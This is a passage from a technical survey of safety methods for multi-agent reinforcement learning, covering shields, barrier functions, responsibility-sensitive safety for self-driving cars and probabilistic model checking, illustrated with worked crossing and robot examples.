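Prices can also lead to safe results. At the crossing, a price is a crash penalty. A price of 7 makes p = q = 0.1 the mixed equilibrium, but learning tends to move away from that point towards a crash-free equilibrium. Alatur and colleagues also cite good experimental results with prices in cooperative games, but without guarantees. Jordan and colleagues mention a price-based method that learns correlated equilibria, where agents can use a shared coin. Other researchers are working on versions that need less communication. *Distributed primal-dual algorithm for constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning under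 coupled policies* (2025) considers agents that exchange prices and policy details only with their neighbours.

### What a limit on expected collisions allows

A limit of 0.01 expected collisions per episode allows 10,000 collisions in a million episodes. The limit also averages over starting conditions, so if 1% of episodes begin in fog, a policy that causes one collision in every foggy episode and none in the others meets it.

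Most of these methods can exceed the limit during training. Penalties rise only after the cost has exceeded the limit, and Jordan and colleagues' theorem does not bound the cost of every policy the agents try. For unknown games, Alatur and colleagues give a version of turn-taking that, with high probability, stays within the limit while exploring. It requires each agent always to have access to a policy that keeps the expected cost below the limit by some margin. If the limit allows an average of one collision per 100 episodes, a million training episodes could still include 10,000 collisions.

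Tightening the limit makes learning slower, because the margin cannot be larger than the limit and the bound on the number of samples grows with the inverse square of the margin. Reducing the limit from 0.01 to 0.0001 therefore multiplies the bound by at least 10,000 if the margin was originally as large as the limit. With a limit of zero, neither this proof nor that of Jordan and colleagues applies, because no policy can have an expected cost below zero. To learn in an unknown environment without ever colliding, agents need a safeguard that acts at every step.

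## Shields that block unsafe joint actions

A shield checks each joint action before it takes effect and blocks any that could lead to a violation of a stated safety property. The agents can learn by any method, because the shield limits only what they do. Bloem and colleagues proposed shields for systems in general in 2015, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted them to a single learning agent.

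### How to build a shield

The designer first writes the safety property, usually in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G p means p holds at every step, and X p means p holds at the next step. For example, "cars A and B are never in the crossing together" becomes G ¬(A in crossing ∧ B in crossing).

The designer also needs a finite model of the environment, which lists its states and the states each joint action can lead to from each of them. Suppose each of two cars is far from the crossing, near it, in it or past it, which gives 16 joint states. The joint state (In, In) is a crash. In each step, a far car can go, which brings it near, or yield, which keeps it far. A near car is moving too fast to stop, so it enters the crossing in the next step and leaves it in the step after.

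A computer then finds the winning region, the set of states from which the right actions can keep the system safe for ever:

1. Start with all the states that do not themselves violate the property.
2. Remove every state in which no joint action is certain to lead to a remaining state.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing left to remove.

At the crossing, step 1 leaves out (In, In). Step 2 removes (Near, Near), because both cars would then enter the crossing together. The other 14 states stay.

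The shield permits a joint action if every state it can lead to is in the winning region. Here it blocks both cars from going when both are far, and nothing else. A check for crashes only one step ahead would allow this, and by the next step no action could prevent a crash.

Some properties also require memory. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry, with a valve that must keep each setting for at least three seconds. A small automaton tracks the recent valve settings, and the shield's state combines the automaton's state with the model's, which gives the shield 602 states. Since up to 2 litres flow in per second and possibly none flow out, opening the valve can add 6 litres before it may close again. The shield therefore refuses to open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

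### What the theorem guarantees

Alshiekh and colleagues proved that a shield preserves the property at every step, during training and afterwards, whatever the agent learns. The proof assumes that the model allows for everything the real environment can do and that the system starts in the winning region. Every state in the winning region has at least one permitted action, and every permitted action keeps the system in that region. The same proof works for several agents if we treat their joint action as one action. Shielded cars therefore never crash, whereas vanishing regret alone allows a crash in one round out of five.

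The shield also restricts the agents as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, that action would create a risk of violation that nothing could later remove. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proves a similar result with its own definition of minimal interference.

Some shields give agents a list of safe actions to choose from. Others let agents propose anything and replace unsafe proposals, which can change what the agents learn. Suppose that when both cars in the crossing game propose Go, the shield picks one at random to yield. Each car then earns 4.5 on average instead of 0. Go now earns more than Yield whether the other car proposes Go (4.5 instead of 2) or Yield (7 instead of 6), so both cars learn to propose Go in every round and rely on the shield to choose which one yields. If someone removed the shield after training, the cars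 would crash in every round.

Designers often penalise an agent when the shield overrules it. If the overruled car loses 10, each car earns −0.5 on average when both propose Go, which recreates a version of the original game. At its mixed equilibrium, each car proposes Go in 2/7 of rounds, and the shield intervenes in about 8% of rounds. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore advise keeping this kind of shield in place after training, with or without penalties.

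### Central and factored shields

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first shields for multiple learning agents. Its centralized shield receives every agent's proposed action. If the joint action is unsafe, the shield substitutes a safe one that changes as few agents' actions as possible.

The experiments used four grid maps, where two agents had to reach their targets without colliding. Each agent earned 100 points for reaching its target and lost 1 per move, 10 for hitting a wall and 30 for a collision. With a higher collision penalty, agents trained by independent Q-learning still collided, and on two maps they learned to give up on their targets.

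The table shows results for CQ-learning, a method in which agents consider each other only where they might conflict. Collision counts are totals over ten test episodes, averaged over ten runs, and rewards are per episode. There were no collisions with either type of shield.

| Map | Collisions, no shield | Reward, no shield | Reward, central shield | Reward, factored shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
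| ISR | 0.4 | 89.5 | 93.9 | 93.7 |
| Pentagon | 0.2 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 84.9 |
| MIT | 0.9 | 30.4 | 73.9 | 38.0 |
| SUNY | 0.3 | 84.8 | 88.4 | 83.8 |

The main objection to central shields is that they do not scale. The numbers of joint states and joint actions grow exponentially with the number of agents, and ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not build a central shield for more than two agents on these maps.

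Factored shields reduce the problem by dividing the map into blocks, here of 3 × 3 cells, each with its own shield. An agent can cross into another block only if both blocks' shields allow it. Otherwise it stays where it is, which is safe for every agent because the shield of its current block already accounts for that possibility.

In two tasks with four agents, factored shields prevented all collisions over 20,000 training episodes. Without them, the agents collided about 207 times in one task and 14,419 times in the other. But factored shields can reduce performance. On the MIT map, agents with factored shields earned about half as much reward as agents with the central shield, and in the task with 14,419 collisions, unshielded agents earned more than those with factored shields. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues also had to choose the blocks by hand. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and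 Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) instead computes shields while the agents are running, so that shields can merge when agents meet and split when they part.

### A separate list for each agent

A central shield must receive every agent's proposed action before any agent acts. If the cars cannot communicate that quickly, each needs its own list of permitted actions, and every combination of one action from each list must be safe.

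When both cars are far from the crossing, the safe joint actions are (Go, Yield), (Yield, Go) and (Yield, Yield). No pair of lists allows exactly these three, because each list contains one or two actions, so a pair allows one, two or four joint actions. If both lists include Go, the cars can crash, so at least one list must leave out Go.

If each car may go only when going is safe whatever the other does, neither may go, so neither gets across. A right-of-way rule is less restrictive. It lets car A go or yield but requires car B to yield until A is no longer far, which allows two of the three safe joint actions.

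*Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) derives such lists automatically from a central shield. For each state, its algorithm starts with one safe joint action, then tries adding actions to each agent's list, keeping an action only if every new combination is safe. Starting from (Yield, Yield), it adds Go to A's list because (Go, Yield) is safe. It then rejects Go for B because that would allow (Go, Go). If it had considered B first, B would have had right of way.

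Each agent must also be able to track the shield's state without seeing the others' actions. The algorithm therefore rejects any action that would make the next state ambiguous, given what all the agents observe.

Melcer and colleagues proved that the resulting lists enforce everything the central shield enforces and that no list is ever empty. But the guarantee holds only if every agent follows its list. The owner of car B could gain by removing the car's shield and making the car always go, since car A would learn to yield.

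The lists are usually only slightly stricter than the central shield. In grid worlds where two agents had five actions each, the central shield permitted an average of 23.30 of the 25 joint actions, and the separate lists permitted 22.07. These averages include many states in which the agents are too far apart to collide. The gap can be much larger where agents compete for the same space. At the crossing, the lists block one in three of the joint actions that the central shield permits.

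On the same four maps, each tested with fixed and with random starting positions, no shielded agents collided during testing, while unshielded agents collided up to 12.3 times per 100 episodes. In five of the eight settings, agents with separate lists earned within 4 points of those with a central shield. In the other three, they earned 5 to 8 points less, although the results varied considerably between runs.

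After 2.5 million training steps on the MIT map, unshielded agents earned 73 points, about as much as shielded ones. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues found a large advantage for shielding on the same map, which may be partly because they trained their agents for less time, although the learning algorithms also differed.

In another task, the agents had momentum but could see only each other's relative position. With random starting positions, unshielded agents committed 116 violations per 100 episodes and earned 33 points, while agents with separate lists committed none and earned 81. Their shields could calculate speeds from successive positions because a shield records what has happened.

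### Contracts between agents

Melcer and colleagues' algorithm gives priority to whichever agent it happens to consider first, even if another arrangement would be better for the team. In *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) search for several safe arrangements in advance and let the agents learn which one works best.

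They call each arrangement a contract. It consists of one promise per agent, written in temporal logic, such as "car B yields while car A is far". A contract must pass two tests:

1. The promises together imply the overall safety property.
2. From the starting state, there are non-empty lists of actions for all the agents such that every combination keeps all the promises, now and in every later step.

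The second test eliminates states as before, but keeps a state only if there are separate lists whose combinations all lead to remaining states.

The earlier *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) puts the agents in order, and each may rely only on promises by agents before it. Adalat and colleagues test all the promises together, so two agents may rely on each other. The proof avoids circularity by working forward in time. All the promises hold at the start, and as long as they have held so far, the lists ensure that they hold after the next step.

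In Pressure Plate, one of the test environments, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third, the runner, goes through to a goal. The safety property requires that the runner always has a way back until it reaches the goal. If the runner's list must be safe whatever the others do, the runner can never go through a door, because someone might step off a plate. A contract in which the other agents promise to stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal lets it go through safely.

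During training, the agents try each certified contract for a block of five or ten episodes. They then usually favour the contract with the best recent team reward, and in most environments they add a bonus for contracts they have not tried much lately. They switch contracts only between episodes, so the safety proof covers each episode in full.

If one of the certified contracts permits the best safe joint policy, restricting the agents to these contracts does not lower the best performance they can safely achieve. However, there is no proof that the agents will find that contract or learn that policy.

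The table gives the number of contracts tested and certified in each of the six environments. It also gives the average training time per million-step run for independent learners using PPO, a common policy-gradient method.

| Environment | Safety property | Contracts tested | Certified | Hours, no shield | Hours, with contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | Gaps between cars stay within limits | 12,001 | 22 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
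| Connector | Reserved routes stay clear | 4,097 | 81 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Flatland | Trains never block each other for good | 4,097 | 337 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Level-Based Foraging | No failed attempt to load food | 4,097 | 390 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Pressure Plate | The runner has a way back | 2 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| RWARE | Idle robots make way for loaded ones | 1,369 | 16 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

Where ordinary separate shields were possible, agents with contracts earned more reward than agents with those shields. The rewards of agents with contracts approached those of a team with a central controller and a central shield. In Connector, RWARE and Pressure Plate, no ordinary separate shields could enforce the chosen property. The ordinary shields had to be safe against any action by a teammate, a stricter requirement than Melcer and colleagues impose, so the results do not show that contracts outperform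 right-of-way lists.

Adalat and colleagues choose contracts by reward rather than by how many actions they permit, because a stricter contract can make coordination easier to learn. The same effect may explain why Melcer and colleagues' separate lists earned 81 points in the task with momentum and hidden speeds, while the less restrictive central shield earned 71.

The training times exclude building the set of certified contracts, the step whose computing time grows fastest. If each agent has 64 possible promises, two agents have 4,096 possible contracts and four have almost 17 million. Testing a contract still requires a model of all the agents' joint states. With contracts, as with Melcer and colleagues' lists, agents can act without a central controller, but only after a large central calculation. Each of the six environments had only two or three learning agents.

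### When the model is wrong

The guarantee depends on a model that people have to write, but this is made easier because the model can leave out everything that does not affect safety. Melcer and colleagues built a grid-world shield that uses only the agents' relative positions, so one shield served all four maps and needed no information about walls or rewards. The computation took about five minutes, even though the shield had 71,130 states before they removed duplicate and unreachable ones.

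Whatever the model includes must be correct. Melcer and colleagues report that several versions of their models had "subtle but serious bugs". A finite model also has to divide continuous positions and speeds into cells. Barrier functions for moving agents avoid this step.

Suppose a yielding car occasionally skids forward and ends up near the crossing. If the model omits skids, A may go while B yields and skids, and the cars reach (Near, Near) despite the shield. If the model includes skids, both cars might skid at once, so even (Yield, Yield) could lead to (Near, Near). The process of elimination then removes (Far, Far) too, and no shield exists for cars that start there. The method treats a one-in-a-million skid the same as a common one.

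### Shields learned from data

Agents can also learn a shield from experience when nobody can supply a model. In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2025), each agent i has a neural network that gives every action a safety score F(i) between 0 and 1. The agent's list contains the actions that score above 0.5. Scaling always gives the best action a score of 1, so no list is ever empty.

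To train these networks, the method predicts whether a joint action is safe using

F = max(D, lowest of the agents' scores F(i)),

where D is another network that sees the whole joint action. Since F is never below the lowest individual score, the prediction for (Go, Go) can be close to 0 only if at least one car gives Go a low score. That car then loses Go from its list. D lets the method still recognise the other joint actions as safe. If B has lost Go, for example, the lowest score for (Yield, Go) is close to 0, but D can be close to 1.

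In a grid world and two layouts of a cooking game, the agents' unsafe actions fell to zero during training. In the grid world, agents initially learned to collide at once, because each step carried a small negative reward and a collision ended the episode. They stopped doing this sooner with the learned shield than with penalties. In the cooking game, shielded agents earned nearly as much reward as unshielded ones, while agents with a large collision penalty failed to learn anything useful.

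The guarantee is much weaker than for a shield built from a model. It holds only if the networks learn the right scores, and the agents have to cause violations to learn what is unsafe. The method also assumes that every state has a safe action, which is false at the crossing if near cars cannot stop. When both cars are far, Go-Go does not itself cause a crash, so the method would count it as safe. It would detect the danger only at (Near, Near), when neither car can stop.

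### Shields that use probabilities

A probabilistic logic shield makes risky actions less likely instead of forbidding them. It multiplies each action's probability by the estimated probability that the action is safe, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose each car would go half the time and expects the other to do the same. Going is then safe with probability 1/2, and yielding is always safe. The weights are 1/4 for Go and 1/2 for Yield, so the shield makes each car go with probability 1/3. If both cars use this shield, the chance of a crash falls from 1/4 to 1/9.

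Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, combined these shields with independent Q-learning and PPO. They found fewer violations and better cooperation in a range of games, including games where only some of the agents had shields. They suggest using the shields to steer agents towards a preferred equilibrium.

Such shields can handle a rare skid because they account for its probability, and each agent can use one independently. But the protection depends on accurate probability estimates, and small risks add up over many steps. If each step is safe with probability 99.9%, independently of the others, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 steps is 63%.

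### Agents that wait for ever

A shield built from a model always leaves at least one safe action, but that action may be to wait. Under the right-of-way rule, B has to wait as long as A stays far from the crossing.

The designer can prevent this by requiring each car to get across within a time limit, such as ten steps. This is a safety property, because ten steps are enough to show a violation. Without the limit, "each car eventually gets across" is a liveness property, which these shields do not enforce. To enforce the limit, the shield has to count how long each car has been waiting, from 0 to 10 steps, which increases the number of joint states from 16 to 1,936. The shield then makes one car go early enough to leave time for the other.

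This works only if the shield controls both cars. If a person drives car A and may stay far from the crossing indefinitely, B must keep yielding in case A goes. No shield can then guarantee that B ever gets across.

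## Keeping moving agents apart: barrier functions and safe distances

A shield needs a model with finitely many states, but robots and cars move through continuous space. Engineers can keep them apart with a barrier function h, which gives each physical state a number that is non-negative exactly when the state is safe. They restrict the agents' controls so that h never falls below zero.

### The barrier condition

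Suppose the centres of two robots must stay at least a distance D apart, and let d be their current distance. A simple barrier function is

h = d² − D².

The barrier condition lets h fall no faster than αh, where the designer chooses the positive number α:

dh/dt ≥ −αh.

As the robots get closer, h shrinks, and so does the rate at which it may fall. If h always fell as fast as the condition allows, it would follow the curve h(0) × e^(−αt), which never reaches zero. Any permitted motion keeps h on or above this curve, so robots that start a safe distance apart stay that way.

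If the robots approach head-on with closing speed v, then dh/dt = −2dv, and the condition becomes

v ≤ α(d² − D²) / (2d).

With D = 1 m and α = 1 per second, the robots may approach each other at up to 1.33 m/s when they are 3 m apart, 0.42 m/s at 1.5 m, and not at all at 1 m. Two robots that start 3 m apart and always approach at the maximum allowed speed are 1.44 m apart after two seconds and 1.03 m after five.

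To avoid coordinating, each robot can take half the limit. It then drives towards the other at no more than 0.67 m/s when they are 3 m apart and 0.21 m/s when they are 1.5 m apart. This is stricter than necessary when one robot is standing still, because the other could safely use the whole limit.

The proof assumes that the robots adjust their speeds continuously. Two robots 1.5 m apart that kept closing at 0.42 m/s would use up their 0.5 m margin in 1.2 seconds, so they have to update their commands much more often than that.

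### Correcting a learned policy

Since the condition does not determine where the robots should go, a learned policy can propose a command, which a filter then replaces with the nearest permitted one. If the policies propose velocities û(i), the filter chooses the velocities u(i) that minimise Σ ‖u(i) − û(i)‖² while meeting the barrier condition for every pair of robots. The condition is linear in the velocities, so this is a quadratic programme, which computers can solve quickly.

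Suppose A is 1.5 m from B, and its policy outputs a velocity of 1 m/s at 60° to the line between them. That is 0.5 m/s towards B and 0.87 m/s sideways. The filter cuts the speed towards B to 0.21 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, so A moves past B.

The filter works with any policy, including one that is still learning. *The Robotarium* (2016) describes a laboratory that lets outside users run their own programs on its robots and filters the commands this way. The method also suits large groups, because each robot can compute its own command and ignore robots that are too far away to matter. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2017) reports tests on a laptop in which an update for 100 robots took 238 milliseconds with a central program and 8 milliseconds with separate ones.

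### Robots that need time to brake

Real robots cannot change speed instantly, and the function d² − D² ignores this limit. Suppose each robot can brake at up to 0.5 m/s², so together they can reduce their closing speed by 1 m/s every second. At a distance of 10 m, the function permits a closing speed of 4.95 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes about 12 m, but the robots have only 9 m before they are too close.

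Wang and colleagues therefore build the braking distance into the function. If the robots' combined braking is a, they need a distance of v²/(2a) to stop closing, so they can still stop in time if

h = √(2a(d − D)) − v

is not negative. In the example, the limit on the closing speed is 4.24 m/s at 10 m, 2 m/s at 3 m and 1 m/s at 1.5 m. The filter now restricts accelerations instead of velocities, and h may fall no faster than γh³ for some positive γ.

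The robots share the work of avoiding collisions in proportion to their braking power, so a robot that brakes twice as hard as its neighbour does two-thirds of the work. In *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2016), the robots can start without knowing their neighbours' limits and estimate them from measurements.

If the robots start in a safe state and always find a command that meets every pairwise condition, they never come too close to each other, so they never crash at the crossing. But the guarantee depends on how neighbouring robots behave and on such a command existing, and it does not ensure that any robot gets across.

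### A neighbour that does not take its share

Suppose two robots that control their speeds directly are 1.5 m apart, and a person steers B towards A at 1 m/s. A's half-share only limits its approach speed to 0.21 m/s. If A approaches at that speed, the robots will be too close in less than half a second. To stay safe, A would have to back away at 0.58 m/s immediately and speed up to almost 1 m/s as B got closer.

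A can plan for this by treating B as an obstacle that never brakes. With the braking limits above, this lowers the permitted closing speed at 3 m from 2 m/s to 1.41 m/s. The calculation still assumes B keeps a constant velocity. A can instead plan for the worst thing B could physically do at every moment, but this requires more space. Even then, no robot can stay away forever from a faster one that chases it.

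### Pairs that are safe and groups that are not

Three robots can be in danger even if every pair is safe. Suppose A stands still in a narrow corridor, and B and C approach from opposite sides. Each is 1.5 m from A and moving at 0.9 m/s, and all three can accelerate or brake at up to 0.5 m/s². They must again stay at least 1 m apart.

A and B are allowed to close at up to 1 m/s and are closing at 0.9 m/s, as are A and C. B and C are 3 m apart, so they are allowed to close at up to 2 m/s and are closing at 1.8 m/s. Every pair therefore passes the test. But B needs 0.81 m to stop and has only 0.5 m before it comes too close to A. A and B count as safe only because A could back away from B towards C, and A and C count as safe only because A could back away from C towards B. A cannot do both, so some pair will come too close whatever the robots do.

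Control theorists call such a state a leaky corner. Wang and colleagues avoid it with a stricter function, which requires that both robots in a pair be able to brake to a stop without coming too close. B would have to be at least 1.81 m from A at this speed. If a robot finds no command that meets all its limits, it brakes as hard as it can until it stops. In a simulation with two robots, the stricter filter altered the robots' commands for 5.4 seconds, compared with 4.5 seconds for the ordinary one.

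### Robots that stop for ever

The crossing shows that barrier functions can keep agents safe but also stop them from reaching their goals. Suppose two cars approach on perpendicular roads, their centres must stay 5 m apart, and α = 1 per second. A car at distance x from the centre of the crossing may then drive at up to h/(4x), which is its half of the shared limit. If both cars start 20 m away and always drive at the highest speed allowed, they begin at 9.7 m/s, slow down together and come to rest about 3.5 m from the centre, so neither gets across.

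A small head start does not get A through. If B starts 20.5 m away instead, both cars still stop, but if B starts 21 m away, A gets through. The two half-shares keep the difference between the squares of the cars' distances constant, and A gets through only if this difference is more than 5² = 25. The difference is 20.25 when B starts 20.5 m away and 41 when B starts 21 m away.

Wang and colleagues have each robot check whether it is standing still even though its original controller is commanding it to move. If so, the robot shifts its command to the left. Two robots that meet head-on then circle clockwise around each other. Random shifts would be less reliable because both robots might move to the same side.

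This resolves a deadlock only if the filter still permits some movement. Robots may also keep moving without making progress. Cars in narrow lanes have no room to circle, so they need a rule about who goes first, like the right-of-way rule for shields.

### Reachability for pairs, learning for groups

Emergency braking does not work for aircraft that must keep flying. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) studies air taxis that cannot fly slower than 60 knots. Their method computes exactly which states are safe for a pair of aircraft, then trains the aircraft to avoid situations in which several pairs conflict.

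The computation for a pair is a form of reachability analysis, which finds the states from which a system can reach, or avoid, some set of other states. For every combination of relative position, heading and speeds, it finds

V = the smallest future distance between the two aircraft if both do their best to stay apart.

If V is below the required distance, no manoeuvre can keep the aircraft far enough apart. V minus the required distance is therefore a barrier function that rules out no more states than necessary. Dynamic programming is used to compute V before the flight, so the aircraft only have to look it up. The computation took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

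The same calculation for many aircraft at once would be far too large. Choi and colleagues therefore compute a second value, V(worst), which assumes that the neighbour does its worst. They prove that an aircraft can stay clear of all its neighbours if two conditions hold:

- V is at least the required distance for every neighbour.
- V(worst) is below the required distance for at most one neighbour.

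The aircraft and that one neighbour can then cooperate to avoid each other, while all the others are far enough away to avoid the aircraft whatever it does. However, the others may get in one another's way, so the result does not guarantee the safety of the whole group.

The complete system has three layers:

1. A learned policy steers each aircraft. During training, it pays a penalty when at least two others are within a conflict distance and approaching.
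2. If several neighbours are close, the aircraft selects the one with the lowest barrier value.
3. A filter replaces the policy's command with the nearest one that is safe for that pair.

The policies train without the filter for the first half of the steps, so that they learn to reach their destinations. Training then adds the filter, with a required distance that starts at zero and gradually increases.

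Choi and colleagues first compared their method with a hand-built barrier function on simulated drones. With four drones, the number used in training, neither had any near-collisions. With eight, near-collisions made up 8.8% of the recorded data for the hand-built function, and their method still had none. They describe this as guaranteed safety, but after 25 episodes without a near-collision, the true rate could still be as high as 11% of episodes, at a 95% confidence level. In a test with three real drones that had to pass through the same two points, drones trained with the filter finished in 13 seconds, compared with 25 seconds for drones trained without it.

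The air taxis were harder to keep apart. In one scenario, eight routes merged into a single corridor to San Francisco. In the other, 16 aircraft used two corridors that crossed. The table gives average travel times in seconds and near-collisions as a percentage of the recorded data, over 25 episodes. A near-collision means two aircraft came closer than the required distance.

| Training | Merging: time | Merging: near-collisions | Crossing: time | Crossing: near-collisions |
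|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 676 | 0.055 | 987 | 0.058 |
| Filter only | 618 | 0.042 | 781 | 0.129 |
| Filter and conflict penalty | 451 | 0.021 | 661 | 0.056 |

The full method shortened journeys by a third in both scenarios. It reduced near-collisions by more than half where routes merged, but hardly at all where they crossed. Training with only the filter more than doubled near-collisions at the crossing. None of the methods eliminated near-collisions, which is consistent with a proof that covers only pairs of agents.

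### Learned barrier functions for large groups

Barrier functions are hard to design by hand for robots with complicated motion and limited controls. In *GCBF+*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2024) trained a graph neural network, which can handle any number of neighbours, to serve as one. It takes the relative positions and movements of everything within a robot's sensing range and returns one value of h for that robot. A second network chooses the robot's command.

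Zhang and colleagues prove that a single function h of this kind can protect a group of any size from collisions. The barrier condition must hold for every robot in every possible arrangement, and h must be negative whenever robots collide. A neighbour's influence on h must also fade to zero at the edge of the sensing range. This keeps h from jumping when a robot comes into range, so h could only go from positive to negative by passing through zero, which the barrier condition prevents.

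Training reduces the total of several penalties on sampled states:

- h falls faster than the condition allows.
- h is not clearly positive in a state from which the current policy stays safe for a set number of simulated steps, usually 32.
- h is not clearly negative in a collision.
- The robot's command differs from the one that a central filter would choose.

The simulated steps matter because a fast robot may be certain to crash even though it has not hit anything yet.

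Zhang and colleagues trained the networks on groups of eight robots in about three hours, then tested them on groups of up to 1,024. In the most crowded tests, which packed all the robots into a fixed area, more than 80% of the robots avoided every collision, so up to about 200 of the 1,024 may have collided at least once. In roomier areas with up to 128 obstacles, more than 98% reached their goals without a collision. Six real drones swapped places 32 times without colliding.

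Hand-built barrier functions did worse overall than GCBF+. With α = 0.1 they were about as safe, but many robots failed to reach their goals. With α = 1 the robots could not brake or turn hard enough to obey the functions' limits. Robots trained by reinforcement learning with a collision penalty almost always reached their goals but collided more often. GCBF+ also left more robots stuck as the crowd grew, because the simple controllers that steer robots to their goals cannot resolve deadlocks. This weakens the paper's claim that the method has no trade-off between safety and performance.

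The theorem does not apply to the trained networks unless someone verifies that they satisfy the barrier condition. Training checks this condition only at sampled states, and it could fail between them. The collisions in the tests show that at least one of the theorem's assumptions did not hold. The network may have violated the condition, or some robots may have started in states where h was already negative.

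Verifying a network requires bounding its output over whole regions of states. For a robot on a plane, each neighbour adds four numbers, two for relative position and two for relative velocity. Five neighbours make 20 numbers, and dividing the range of each into ten parts gives 10^20 regions. Better methods need fewer regions, but Zhang and colleagues call formal verification of their network "difficult, if not impossible". They point out that verifying neural networks is NP-complete in general, so no known method is efficient in every case.

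DG-PPO, a later method, learns a barrier function without a model of how the robots move. In drone tests by Choi and colleagues, near-collisions made up 0.04% of DG-PPO's recorded data with four drones and 9.1% with eight. The share rose this much when the number of drones only doubled, so each method needs to be tested with larger groups on each task.

### Responsibility-sensitive safety

Self-driving cars share public roads with drivers who have no barrier function. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) propose a set of rules for this setting called responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS). All three worked at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems.

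The best-known rule sets the minimum gap between two cars in the same lane:

gap = v(r)ρ + ½aρ² + (v(r) + aρ)²/(2b) − v(f)²/(2c),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v(r) and v(f) are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car brakes at its maximum rate c while the rear car accelerates at its maximum rate a until it responds and then brakes at only b. The first three terms add up to the distance that the rear car travels before it stops, and the last is the front car's stopping distance.

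Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 1 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and c = 8 m/s². The rear car could travel 20 + 1 + 60.5 = 81.5 m before stopping, and the front car could stop in 25 m, so the minimum gap is 56.5 m. If the gap becomes too small, the rear car must start braking at b or harder within its response time and continue until the gap is safe again.

Robots with barrier functions share the work of avoiding each other, but under this rule the rear car does all of it. This prevents the conflict that trapped the robot in the corridor, because a car never has to speed up to protect itself from the car behind. Other rules cover sideways movement and right of way. At a crossing, a car with priority must still brake if the other car clearly won't yield.

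If every car follows the rules, there should be no collisions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms this for movement along a lane. Its proof is machine-checked in KeYmaera X, a program for proving properties of systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that the original rules are written as equations of motion and not in formal logic, so one cannot derive their logical consequences. It supplies a version in formal logic.

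### Other drivers and the choice of numbers

The main criticism of RSS concerns drivers who break the rules. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) notes that there is always someone who drives recklessly. With such drivers on the road, RSS guarantees only that a car following the rules will not be responsible for an accident, so its passengers may still be hurt.

Even responsibility for an accident can be unclear. RSS assigns it to the car that failed to respond properly after the situation became dangerous. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* adds delays to the model. With delays, two cars can register the start of the danger at different times, and it is no longer obvious that every accident has such a moment.

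The guarantee also depends on the assumed numbers. If the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the rear car can follow every rule and still hit it at about 6 m/s. More cautious values, such as b = 3 m/s² and c = 10 m/s², prevent this but increase the minimum gap from 56.5 m to 81.7 m. For cars 5 m long, this reduces the maximum capacity of one lane at this speed from about 1,170 cars per hour to 830. Other drivers are also more likely to cut into a longer gap, which makes it too short again.

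Industry standards cover these assumptions. IEEE, an international association of engineers, published standard 2846 in 2022. According to IEEE's *VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety* page, it sets a minimum list of assumptions about what other road users can reasonably be expected to do. A manufacturer can use them in RSS or in another safety model.

IEEE (2026) reports that an amendment in May 2026 added scenarios and types of road user. A companion document, IEEE 3321, came out in April 2025 and advises manufacturers on how to apply the assumptions, including how to choose and check their numerical values. IEEE warns that following this advice does not guarantee that the overall system is safe.

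## Checking learned joint policies by model checking

Model checking automatically and exhaustively checks a mathematical model of a system against a stated property. It can examine agents' policies before deployment, whereas shields and barrier functions restrict agents while they act. For learning agents, it can test whether their learned joint policy satisfies the property, or whether the property would hold if every agent pursued its own goal rationally.

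### From a joint policy to a Markov chain

If every agent in a Markov game keeps to a fixed policy, each joint action has a known probability in each state, and averaging over the joint actions gives one probability for each next state. The game is then a Markov chain, which moves between states at random, and the agents have no choices left to make. A probabilistic model checker, such as PRISM or Storm, can compute the probability that the chain ever reaches a bad state.

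Engineers often write the requirement in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). For example, P≤0.01 [F crash] means that the probability of ever reaching a crash is at most 1%.

Suppose two cars approach the crossing from the shield example, where a far car can go or yield and a near car can no longer stop. In each step, each far car goes with probability 1/3. Let x be the chance that two far cars ever crash. In the next step, both go with probability 1/9, and a crash is then certain. Both yield with probability 4/9 and are back where they started. Otherwise one car gets a step ahead, and the two are never in the crossing together. Therefore

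x = 1/9 + (4/9)x,

which gives x = 1/5. The risk per encounter is higher than the 1/9 per round at the mixed equilibrium because cars that both yield have to try again. A model checker sets up one such equation for every state and solves them all together.

If A goes with probability p and B with probability q, the same reasoning gives x = pq/(p + q − pq). When A goes 99% of the time and B 1%, x is 0.9999%, just within a 1% limit.

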